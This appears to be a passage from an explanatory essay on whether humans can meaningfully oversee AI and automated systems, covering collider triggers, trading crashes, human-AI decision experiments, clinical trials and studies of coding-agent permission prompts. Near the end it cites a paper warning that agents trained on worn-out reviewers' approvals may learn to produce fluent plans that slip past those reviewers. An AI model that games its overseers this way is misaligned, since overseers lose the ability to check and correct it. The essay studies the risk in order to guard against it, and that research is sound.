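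The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), by the technology executive Tony Bader, applies the point to offices. A recruiter approves a shortlist after software has ranked the applicants, summarized the evidence and put one name first. The deadline is close and disagreeing takes extra work, so the recruiter goes along with the software's choice. Bader doesn't measure how often this happens, but his description shows that approval can be nominal even when the decision involves no difficult mathematics. The recruiter could understand every application on the list but defers because doing so would take all afternoon.

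The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, raises similar doubts about Karnofsky's tools. The more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers. Even Google Maps changes the traffic on whole streets, because so many drivers follow its recommendations. Gwern also cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may omit the one drawback that matters to people. *Tools versus agents*, another post on Karnofsky's distinction, gives an example of how bad such an omission could be. Someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone would refuse the first plan if it were described plainly, but someone shown only a forecast that suffering will fall to zero might accept it.

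Militaries have run into the same difficulty with weapons that select their own targets. They commonly require an operator "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics find this requirement too loose, because the operator may know little about the situation, have very little time, and see the information in a form that favors one answer. Campaigners and scholars therefore began to ask for *meaningful* human control, without agreeing on what that meant.

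*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on work on free will to give "meaningful human control" a philosophical basis. It sets two conditions, which are quoted in full in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study with physicians. *Tracking* requires a system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. *Tracing* requires that the system's actions can be traced back to a proper moral understanding held by at least one person who designed or uses it.

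*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains tracking as a match between the system's behavior and its controllers' reasons, so that when the reasons change, the behavior changes too. This does not depend on anyone pressing a button. Suppose the company decides that time off to care for a child should not count against an applicant. If the ranking tracks that reason, two applications that differ only in such a gap should rank equally, and the company can test this without understanding the model. If they don't rank equally, the ranking fails the condition, even if a recruiter approves the shortlist. Tracing requires that someone at the company or its supplier knew what the software was doing to these applicants and accepted responsibility for it.

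The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* found the tracing condition in 17 of the works it covered and the tracking condition in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential. The phrase "relevant moral reasons" also leaves open whose reasons count. A company may have a reason for wanting young staff, but a ranking that tracked that reason would be worse as a result.

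For a single decision, a simpler test is often enough: could the person have refused for a reason that bears on whether the decision is right? Refusing at random doesn't count. The person must also have been able to find that reason in the time available, and their refusal must have been able to change what happened. A driver who sees a flooded road and ignores the directions passes easily, even with no idea how the program chose the route. So does a recruiter who phones a former employer and learns that the top applicant invented a job.

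The same recruiter fails the test for applicant number 21, whose name they never saw. Reading a random 100 of the rejected applications would take five hours and might show that the software had rejected strong candidates. The recruiter would then have a relevant reason to refuse the whole ranking, but still could not rescue any particular applicant whose application they had not read.

How often people refuse does not settle this question. If the software is good, a careful recruiter might approve its choices for months, and so would a careless one, so their approval rates would look the same. Slipping in a few bad recommendations would help to tell them apart. The answer can also be partial. Someone may be able to spot a false employment record but have no way of spotting that the model penalizes a regional accent in recorded interviews.

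An approver who fails the test adds little protection. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can earn money for itself once a user approves. A safety evaluation might rate it as much less dangerous than an agent that needs no approval, but the risks are similar if the user approves everything. Bader's remedies would help because they give people grounds to refuse and a way to do it. He wants employees to see the alternatives, have enough evidence to assess a recommendation, and have a workable way to challenge it. If managers must justify every departure from the software but never have to justify following it, he expects oversight to become "ceremonial".

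### Facts for machines, aims for people

People could stay in charge of decisions they cannot fully follow by dividing the work with machines. Machines would establish the facts and forecast the results of each option, and people would choose the aims and settle the trade-offs. When a company is hiring a salesperson, for example, the software might forecast that one finalist would sell more and the other would help colleagues more. The manager would then decide which the company would rather have.

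The philosopher Ruth Chang's work on hard choices gives a reason to think that more data could not replace the manager's role. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) illustrates this with a person who could become an accountant or a musician. Accounting is better for financial security and music for artistic pleasure, and neither career seems better overall. If the two were equally good, an extra $500 a year for the accountant should tip the balance, but it often doesn't. Chang concludes that the options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

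When options are on a par, there is no right answer for an AI to find. A person chooses by committing to one of them, for example by becoming someone who puts art before security, and the commitment gives them a new reason for the choice. Kozlovski extends this to organizations, which may have to choose between teamwork and individual efficiency. A program could easily pick one, but a company that used it would lose the chance to decide what sort of company to be.

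The $500 step is open to challenge. Someone who lifts two sacks of flour and cannot tell which is heavier still won't be able to tell after adding a gram to one, yet one sack may well be heavier. If careers are like sacks of flour, there is a right answer that people know too little to see, and a machine that knew more might see it. Chang would say that the sacks can be compared on a single scale, weight, while security and artistic pleasure have no common scale. This disagreement is about the nature of value, so more data about careers would not settle it.

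People can also hand over a choice on purpose and remain in charge in a broader sense. Wheeler mentions tennis players who spin a racket to decide who serves first, giving up control because that suits them. A manager who cannot choose between two finalists on a par might let the software pick. That seems harmless once, but a company that did it for every hire would end up with a character nobody had chosen.

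A more serious problem for the division is that people often cannot say what they want until they understand their options. The manager may sincerely rank sales above everything else, then realize this aim was wrong on learning that the strongest sellers in the old records drove their colleagues out within a year. Wiener's war-game machine raises the same problem, since it could win by the rules it had learned and still leave the country in ruins. Wood and Rebera argue that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants whom soldiers may lawfully attack, but miss the things that would make a good soldier hold fire, and that nobody could train it on every factor that might matter.

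So the people who set the aims need some understanding of the options, though not of the calculation behind them. The manager has to know that a high score tends to go with driving colleagues away, but doesn't have to see the model's weights. Someone also has to choose which consequences to report, and if the software does this, it influences both the facts people see and the aims they set. The company can reduce that influence by asking former colleagues, or by hiring a few people under each policy and watching how they work out, and then adjust the aim for the next round. When a decision can't be reversed, such as launching a missile, there is no next round, so whoever sets the aim has to understand beforehand what it would lead to.

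## Does having more data than people can read force machines to decide?

The argument for delegation starts from the premises that some domains have more data than people can comprehend and that someone or something must still make decisions there. Both were true of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva that CERN switched off in June 2026 for an upgrade lasting until 2030. Its detectors produced far more data than anyone could store, so machines permanently discarded nearly all of it within a second.

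### Throwing away collisions

The LHC sent bunches of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometer ring and made them cross inside its detectors, the best known of which are ATLAS and CMS. *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment* (2024) reports that each lap had 3,564 slots in which bunches could cross and that a bunch made 11,245 laps a second, which comes to about 40 million slots a second. Some slots were empty, so bunches crossed nearly 30 million times a second, with about 50 proton collisions in each crossing.

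A person who looked at one slot a second, without sleeping, would need about 463 days to get through one second of data. Storing all the data was also impractical. *The ATLAS Trigger System* (Toffolin, 2026) gives the size of one crossing in the main ATLAS records as 1.5 megabytes, so keeping every crossing would have meant writing about 45 terabytes a second.

Each detector therefore had a *trigger*, a system that selects which crossings to keep. In CMS, the first stage (Level 1) ran on custom hardware and had about 4 microseconds for each crossing, according to *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026). It used only coarse readings and passed on at most 110,000 crossings a second. The second stage ran more careful software on ordinary processors and kept a few thousand of these. In ATLAS, the second stage cut about 100,000 crossings a second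 to about 3,000, using some 60,000 processor cores and typically taking up to 300 milliseconds for each crossing.

No person could have approved these decisions, because people take about 200 milliseconds to react to anything, 50,000 times longer than Level 1 had.

But the amount of data was only part of the reason. ATLAS still kept 3,000 crossings every second, which would take a person 50 minutes to look at, and it ran for years. Physicists don't look at most of those crossings. They write programs that search the whole collection, argue about the results and try again, and they can take their time because the data stay in storage. In 2018, CMS "parked" about 3,000 extra crossings a second, storing them raw until it had computers free to process them. People could no more read all the parked data than the discarded data, but they didn't have to decide right away what to do with them.

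How much the experiments had to discard also depended on design and money. The CMS team calls its limit of about 100,000 crossings a second after Level 1 a hard constraint, because the detector could not send out data any faster. The limits on computing and storage were softer, since the team could buy more of both. The team also saved 8-kilobyte summaries of some crossings instead of full records, which let it keep another 5,000 a second in 2018. *The LHCb Experiment* (2026) describes how LHCb, another experiment on the ring, removed its hardware stage for the last run so that software on graphics processors could examine every crossing.

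Operators sometimes defocused or separated the beams slightly to reduce the number of collisions in each crossing, but they could not have slowed the LHC to a human pace and still done the physics. It delivered 54 million billion proton collisions to each of ATLAS and CMS, according to CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons*. At one crossing a second, delivering them would have taken about 34 million years, so this task had to be delegated to machines.

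### Who writes the rules and checks them

The trigger follows a *menu* of selection rules. One CMS rule from 2018 kept a crossing if it contained a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) with little other activity around it and a momentum of at least 24 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) perpendicular to the beam. *Performance of the CMS high-level trigger during LHC Run 2* (2024) describes menus of about 600 rules each. The CMS team deployed roughly a dozen menus a year and set the thresholds to suit its scientific goals. About a third of the recording capacity went to searches for new physics and another third to measurements such as those of the Higgs boson.

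Anyone could learn the muon rule in a few minutes, but the trigger still had operational autonomy.

A crew in the ATLAS control room monitored the trigger around the clock, with experts on call for the menu, the software and data quality. *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) adds that when the trigger failed to reach a decision, it saved the event to a separate "debug stream" for staff to investigate. *The CMS trigger system* (2016) reports that the CMS team calculated how often each rule should fire at a given beam intensity and compared this with the actual rate. The team watched about 20 of its 400 rules especially closely, and for some it could detect changes of 5–10%.

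Discarded crossings are harder to check. The detectors save a small random sample regardless of content, and physicists can test a menu on it to see what its rules would reject. *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (Emami, Tosciri and colleagues, 2026) used one such sample of 1.99 million crossings. A process that happens once in a billion crossings would have about a 1 in 500 chance of appearing in that sample, and physicists built the collider to find such rare events.

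### Networks that flag unusual collisions

Rules written for expected particles may throw away unexpected ones. Vami (2026) points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that this limits every later analysis, because nobody can study a crossing that the trigger rejected. CMS therefore added two neural networks to Level 1, and both ran throughout 2024.

Both networks are based on *autoencoders*, which learn to compress data and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary crossings rebuilds ordinary ones well and strange ones badly, so its error can measure how strange a crossing is. One network, AXOL1TL, works from a list of the particles and energy totals that the trigger has identified. The other, CICADA, uses raw energy readings from before that step. Running a whole autoencoder would take too long, so AXOL1TL uses only the compressing half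 and computes its score from that half's output, while CICADA uses a small network trained to predict a larger one's score.

*Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) reports that each calculation took 50–80 billionths of a second. In 2024 the two networks selected more than four billion crossings, including almost 740 million that no other Level 1 algorithm would have kept. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that a new version of AXOL1TL in 2025 caught more of most kinds of simulated new particle than the previous version did at the same total rate. ATLAS was more cautious with its own network, GELATO, whose first stage was accepting only one crossing a second, against a target of 500.

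Nobody specified what these networks should look for, and no physicist could write down their rule as they could for the muon. But people still chose the training data, the inputs and the score a crossing needed to be kept. They set that score so that crossings only the networks selected added less than 1% to the Level 1 rate. The CMS Collaboration says these caps made it practical to use the networks in a live detector. The networks also need regular retraining, because changes in the beam or the detector shift the scores. And although they were meant to find anything unusual, they tend to select busy, high-energy crossings, most of which the older rules already catch.

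The networks also don't decide what counts as a discovery. Physicists haven't yet searched the crossings that only the networks kept, but Vami describes how they might interpret an anomaly. In a test on recorded data, the CMS team trained a classifier to find unusual sprays of particles without telling it what to look for. The team then scrambled one input at a time to see which mattered most to the classifier. The unusual sprays had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a b quark and split into three prongs. Together, these properties identify the top quark, which physicists have known about since 1995.

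Emami and colleagues propose a "self-driving trigger" that adjusts its own thresholds as conditions change, because people can take weeks or months to revise a trigger menu. So far they have tested it on simulations and on CMS data from 2016. It may well collect better data, but physicists ran the LHC for three long periods with menus they tuned themselves, so they aren't forced to adopt it. Physicists would also still decide what to reward the system for, such as catching a particular signal or saving computing time.

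### Trading faster than people can follow

Automated trading is also too fast for people to approve each trade, but trading shares doesn't require that speed. People traded shares with one another for centuries without it.

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. US regulators traced the crash to a fund that had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, when traders were already nervous. The program's target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' computers bought contracts and quickly passed them among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Futures prices began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.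 Researchers still disagree about how much high-frequency traders were to blame.

The selling program's rule fits in one sentence, and its main input was a single number. People could easily have understood the rule, but they could not work out in time how all the other programs in the market were responding to it.

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. Its technicians had installed new software on seven servers but missed an eighth, where the new instructions triggered old code. That code kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled them. Regulators found that it sent millions of orders while handling 212 from customers. The staff had time to step in but did not know what was wrong. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which increased the losses.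 Wiener had warned that an off switch is of little use to people who don't know when to use it or what to turn off.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the flash crash of 2010 led to new limits on trading, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. US exchanges had introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of 1987, but the flash crash did not trip them. Regulators then added pauses for individual stocks and tightened the market-wide rules. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%, except near the close. At 20% it stops until the next day. The 7% limit halted trading on four days in March 2020. Software has to trigger the halt because a person would be too slow, but people then have 15 minutes to work out what is happening.

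Exchanges can also slow trading down all the time. IEX, a US stock exchange, delays orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fiber. This keeps the fastest traders from exploiting prices that the exchange is about to update. The delay is far too short for a person to approve a trade, but an exchange could hold one auction an hour instead. Investors would then have to wait to trade and might get worse prices. Still, exchanges and regulators choose the speed of the market, even though a trader who slowed down alone would lose money to faster rivals.

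### Forecasts and protein structures

*Moral Responsibility or Obedience* (Boland, 2025) mentions that Microsoft trained its weather model Aurora on more than a million hours of data about the Earth. Someone who spent a minute on each hour of data would need almost two years to get through it. But Aurora produces a forecast, such as the likely path of a cyclone, that a mayor can read in a minute. The mayor then usually has hours or days to decide whether to evacuate the coast. That decision also depends on things the forecast leaves out, such as how many residents have cars and whether a false alarm would lead people to ignore the next warning.

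AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species and gives a confidence score for each part of the predicted shape. Its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, and looking at one a minute would take about 380 years. A chemist searching for a drug can still pick one protein, study its predicted shape and decide whether to test a compound against it in the laboratory. If the chemist ignores a structure, it will still be in the database next year, whereas the data from a discarded particle collision is lost.

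In both cases the first premise is true, but the second does not follow from it. There is more data than anyone could read, yet people have time to make every decision that has to be made.

### When a machine has to act first

An airbag is the reverse case, because its sensors supply only a few numbers. Its rule is roughly to inflate when the car slows violently enough. A driver could easily understand that rule but couldn't apply it in the few hundredths of a second available.

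| Case | Too much data to read? | Time to decide | If nobody acts | Does a machine have to act first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider trigger | Yes | Microseconds at Level 1 | The data are lost for good | Yes |
| Airbag | No | Hundredths of a second | The driver may die | Yes |
| Share trading | Often | As little as the exchange allows | The trade doesn't happen | Only in a market that runs at machine speed |
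| Cyclone forecast | Yes | Hours or days | People stay in the cyclone's path | No |
| Protein structure | Yes | Months or years | The structure stays in the database | No |

So people have to accept operational autonomy when they cannot meet a deadline and nobody can reverse what happens by default if they miss it. Having more data than people can read is neither necessary nor sufficient to force it.

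Even when a person could make each decision in time, there can be too many decisions for people to keep up. If *n* decisions arrive every second and each takes a person *t* seconds, an organization needs *n* × *t* people working at once. Ten decisions a second at 30 seconds each would take 300 people, which a large company could afford. Forty million a second at one second each would take 40 million people. Hiring more people also doesn't shorten *t*, so it cannot help if an answer is due in less than *t* seconds.

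What happens by default matters because a deadline is a problem only if waiting does harm. CMS could leave its parked data untouched for months, and an exchange can suspend trading while people investigate. Delegation is strictly necessary only if people cannot gain time in ways like these without giving up the task itself. The collider and the airbag meet that condition, but trading does not, because people could still buy and sell shares in a slower market.

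Even when a machine has to act first, people can decide what it is for, what it may do, how they will check it and when it must stop. Level 1 could only keep or discard a crossing. Knight's software could go on buying and selling with the firm's money, and a strict limit on the shares it could accumulate would have cut the losses without slowing ordinary trades.

### Narrow tools for the fast parts

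Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, think few real-world tasks require superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they say engineers are good at building "tightly scoped automated tools" for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole. They prefer methods such as audits, monitoring and circuit breakers to having a person approve every action, since either the person approves actions without checking them or the system loses out to a less safe competitor.

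The collider fits their description well. Physicists controlled the whole experiment, but nearly everything they knew about the collisions had passed through the trigger. If its rules were discarding a new particle, they would have had little chance of noticing. Keeping control of a whole system therefore requires independent information about what the fast tool is doing. Random samples provide some, but they miss rare events.

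Narayanan and Kapoor's approach fits trading less well. Each program in the flash crash was a narrow tool with an owner, but nobody was in charge of how the programs affected one another. The closest thing to overall control was the exchange's five-second pause, which was also automatic. The approach can work in such a market only if somebody has the authority to halt everyone's trading at once and has set the conditions for doing so in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and war has no equivalent of an exchange that can halt both sides.

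Boland, by contrast, argues that AI agents "will have to make ethical decisions in novel contexts without human supervision", and expects people to accept this first in emergencies such as disaster triage. Suppose an earthquake leaves 200 people injured and five medics on the scene. If a medic needs 30 seconds to assess each person, the first round takes 20 minutes. Someone could bleed to death in that time, even though a medic can understand every injury.

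Machines could help a great deal by assessing everyone at once. In one of Boland's examples, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, teams build robotic systems to do this. But if medics still have to treat the injured, a system can send them a ranked list as quickly as it could issue orders, and a medic who sees something it missed can overrule it. That would change if robots also gave the treatment and had lost contact with the medics. Narrow tools would be less useful then too, because designers can only write a narrow rule for a situation they have foreseen. The physicists had years to decide what their trigger should keep, but a robot in a collapsed building might have to choose between two patients in a situation nobody had considered.

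## Does human approval still help when the AI is better?

A medic who can overrule a machine's ranking of the injured will sometimes correct a mistake and sometimes override a ranking that was right. If the medic spoils good rankings more often than they correct bad ones, patients would be better off if the medic left the rankings alone. If that is common, the argument from inferiority gets stronger, because people would have a reason to give up overruling a better AI as well as to let it decide.

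### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. Many tried several setups or measures, which gave 370 results in all.

The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a slight correction for small samples. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

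People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the 10-point test, adding the AI would raise people's scores by 6.4 points but still leave them 2.3 points below whichever was better alone.

Whether combining a person with an AI helped depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In a bird identification task with the same setup, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people who saw the AI's answer scored 90%.

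Suppose the hotel group's mistakes had nothing to do with the AI's. Out of 100 reviews, both would be right on about 40 and both wrong on about 12, and they would disagree on the other 48. The AI would be right in 33 of those disagreements and the person in 15. Always siding with the AI would give 73 right answers, and always siding with whoever was right would give 88. The group's score of 69 means that people picked the right side in only about 29 of the 48 disagreements, because they had useful knowledge but could not tell when to use it.

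Malone offers a similar explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*: people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. The pooled experiments did not test this hypothesis directly, but it identifies the skill an approver needs, which is knowing when to trust the AI. Someone who can overrule an AI improves its accuracy only if they are right more often than it is *in the cases where they overrule it*, which is possible even if they are less accurate overall.

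The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a performance loss when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

In more than 95% of the setups, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so the findings bear fairly directly on human approval. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The results varied widely, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or bank. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that keeping people involved may be worthwhile, even if it lowers average accuracy somewhat, if they prevent rare but very damaging errors.

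The experiments may also be a poor guide to real work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session and never learned which answers were right, so they could not learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 papers included feedback. Human–AI combinations tended to beat the better of the two alone when people got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's answer (*g* = 0.3), but did clearly worse when people got only explanations (*g* = −0.31). This is suggestive at best, because none of the experiments varied the feedback itself and the positive figure comes from just 24 results.

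### Newer experiments

Most of the AI in those experiments was an older kind that classifies or predicts. Vaccaro's team had hoped that generative AI, which writes text and makes images, would combine better with people. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report an update covering 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. AI agents did almost all the work of the update. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, since most researchers never measured the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task.

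Medical trials show a similar pattern. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 doctors difficult written kidney cases, with or without suggestions from GPT-5. They also cite a 2026 trial in which doctors used AI in workflows designed for collaboration. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an earlier trial of 50 doctors, some with access to GPT-4. The trials scored doctors differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

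| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cases, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Collaborative workflows | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| General diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |

The kidney trial also shows that doctors more often failed to benefit from the AI's good suggestions than were misled by its bad ones. In 178 cases a doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's suggestion was right, but the doctor switched to a correct answer in only 85 of them. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion. However, the AI was usually right, so few of those 69 answers were followed by a bad suggestion.

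*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) asked 101 US physicians to write treatment plans for the kind of case that a general doctor refers to a specialist. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the physicians still scored below leading models working alone, largely because they left out good advice that the AI had given them. Their plans would have beaten both their actual work and the AI's if they had added all of that advice, so the physicians were contributing things the AI had missed.

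Wu and colleagues found that following the AI's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and that most of the serious errors were things the AI failed to recommend. Doctors who only approve or reject a finished plan will find it hard to notice what is missing, but they have a better chance if they write their own plan first and then compare the two.

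Doctors can also refuse an AI's advice for good reasons. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a study with nine primary care physicians. One rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid drug before a second test had confirmed the diagnosis. The physicians' plans improved with AI, and they made very few changes for the worse.

All of these doctors worked from written cases, which are tidier than real ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled ten studies of clinicians using language models and judged the evidence highly uncertain. The best evidence from real care is a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual double reading, with 44%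 less reading. The trial didn't test AI alone, so it can't show whether AI would have done better without the radiologists.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with scans because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested that explanation yet.

### Trusting too little and too much

The doctors in the kidney trial erred mostly by ignoring good advice. The meeting report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes the same problem in a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard. The radiologists had help from an AI that was better than most of them, but their accuracy did not improve on average, because they gave its advice too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the scans it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians,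 who would see its assessment only when they were unsure.

The opposite error is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The drop could be much smaller in a clinic, because real systems err much less often than the fake one and no patient's health was at stake in the experiment. Training may not be enough to prevent the bias. In another trial, 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, yet those given deliberately flawed advice still reasoned worse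 than those given sound advice.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether people are coming to trust an AI or becoming careless. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a US health system through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in their first year with it, but only 12% by the second year. Patient death rates stayed about the same, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped looking as hard.

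### Approving one command after another

Checking whether a diagnosis is right can be difficult for doctors, but many approvals require much less work. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before running many of those commands, and a user may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day.

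Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of how well people handle approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A separate AI classifier that reviews each action blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

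The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate didn't change.

The automated check blocked nearly all the commands that testers refused, missing just 6. It also blocked 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a small gain that would have required somebody to answer every prompt.

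Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it run longer without interruption, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs. People guarding their own files might read more carefully. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

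In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and most of the commands are harmless. When Claude Code presents a plan for a piece of work and asks whether to go ahead, users reject 39% of the plans. Some of that gap must arise because a plan offers more to disagree with than a routine command does, but the same people who approve nearly every command plainly do read the plans.

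The commands in this study were clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals, so most of them could presumably have seen the problem if they had stopped to read. People don't lose the ability to understand a command after 50 prompts, so the fall from 17% to 5% looks like a failure of attention. The study supports an argument for delegation based on how bad people are at staying alert through a long series of nearly identical requests, but not one based on their inability to understand those requests.

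### How supervision wears down the supervisor

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse over time, because "oversight degrades the overseer." The paper builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practices and the less the operator knows about what is happening. But the operator still has to handle the rare, difficult cases, which require the most skill.

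Mitchell and her co-authors say that with AI agents, this happens over different timescales. Within a session, people tire of prompts and stop reading them. Over months, they do less of the underlying work and lose the expertise they would need to spot a mistake. Developers may then worsen the problem by treating approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model. Tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training could favor agents that produce confident, oversimplified plans. They present this last step as a risk rather than something they have observed.

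The tester study fits the part about fatigue well, but the evidence for lasting loss of skill is thinner. In the study that Sánchez found most relevant, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers used AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to notice adenomas, but the study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could also have lowered the rate.

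Mitchell and her co-authors propose six groups of remedies. Some add *strategic friction*, such as having users write down their own view before they see the agent's. Under *decision design*, the developer works out which actions need a person, lets the user review related changes together, and leaves whatever takes no judgment to automated checks. *Behavioral monitoring* includes planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same.

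Employers can have staff regularly do the work without AI. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a similar practice at airlines, which encourage pilots to fly by hand. Employers can also schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and drop output targets that penalize careful reading. They can choose reviewers who know the subject and don't benefit from approving the work.

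One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that developers will eventually make AI so reliable that nobody needs to watch it. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this is possible, and that AI trained on the approvals of worn-out reviewers may learn to get past those reviewers.

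Their remedies come from research on aviation, medicine and interface design, and few people have tried them on AI agents. The remedies may also be unpopular. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them think harder, even when those systems reduce overreliance, and planting errors or timing reviews is workplace surveillance. But these critics of current agents and the company that sells one agree that people should not have to approve every action.

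### What people should still approve

If a person catches six more problems in a thousand and gets worse with every hour, asking them to approve each command protects almost nobody. It can even do harm, because that person can be blamed when the whole system fails. The Straits Times article quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

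But the AI's better performance in the experiments above doesn't mean people should stop deciding what it is for, what it may not do, and which plans it may carry out. Nearly all of those experiments had known correct answers. A hotel review was fake or genuine, and a kidney patient had one disease or another, so researchers could say that the AI was better and that a person who overruled it had made a mistake. An AI that programs better than its user can still plan the wrong feature, and a user who rejects the plan for that reason hasn't made that kind of mistake.

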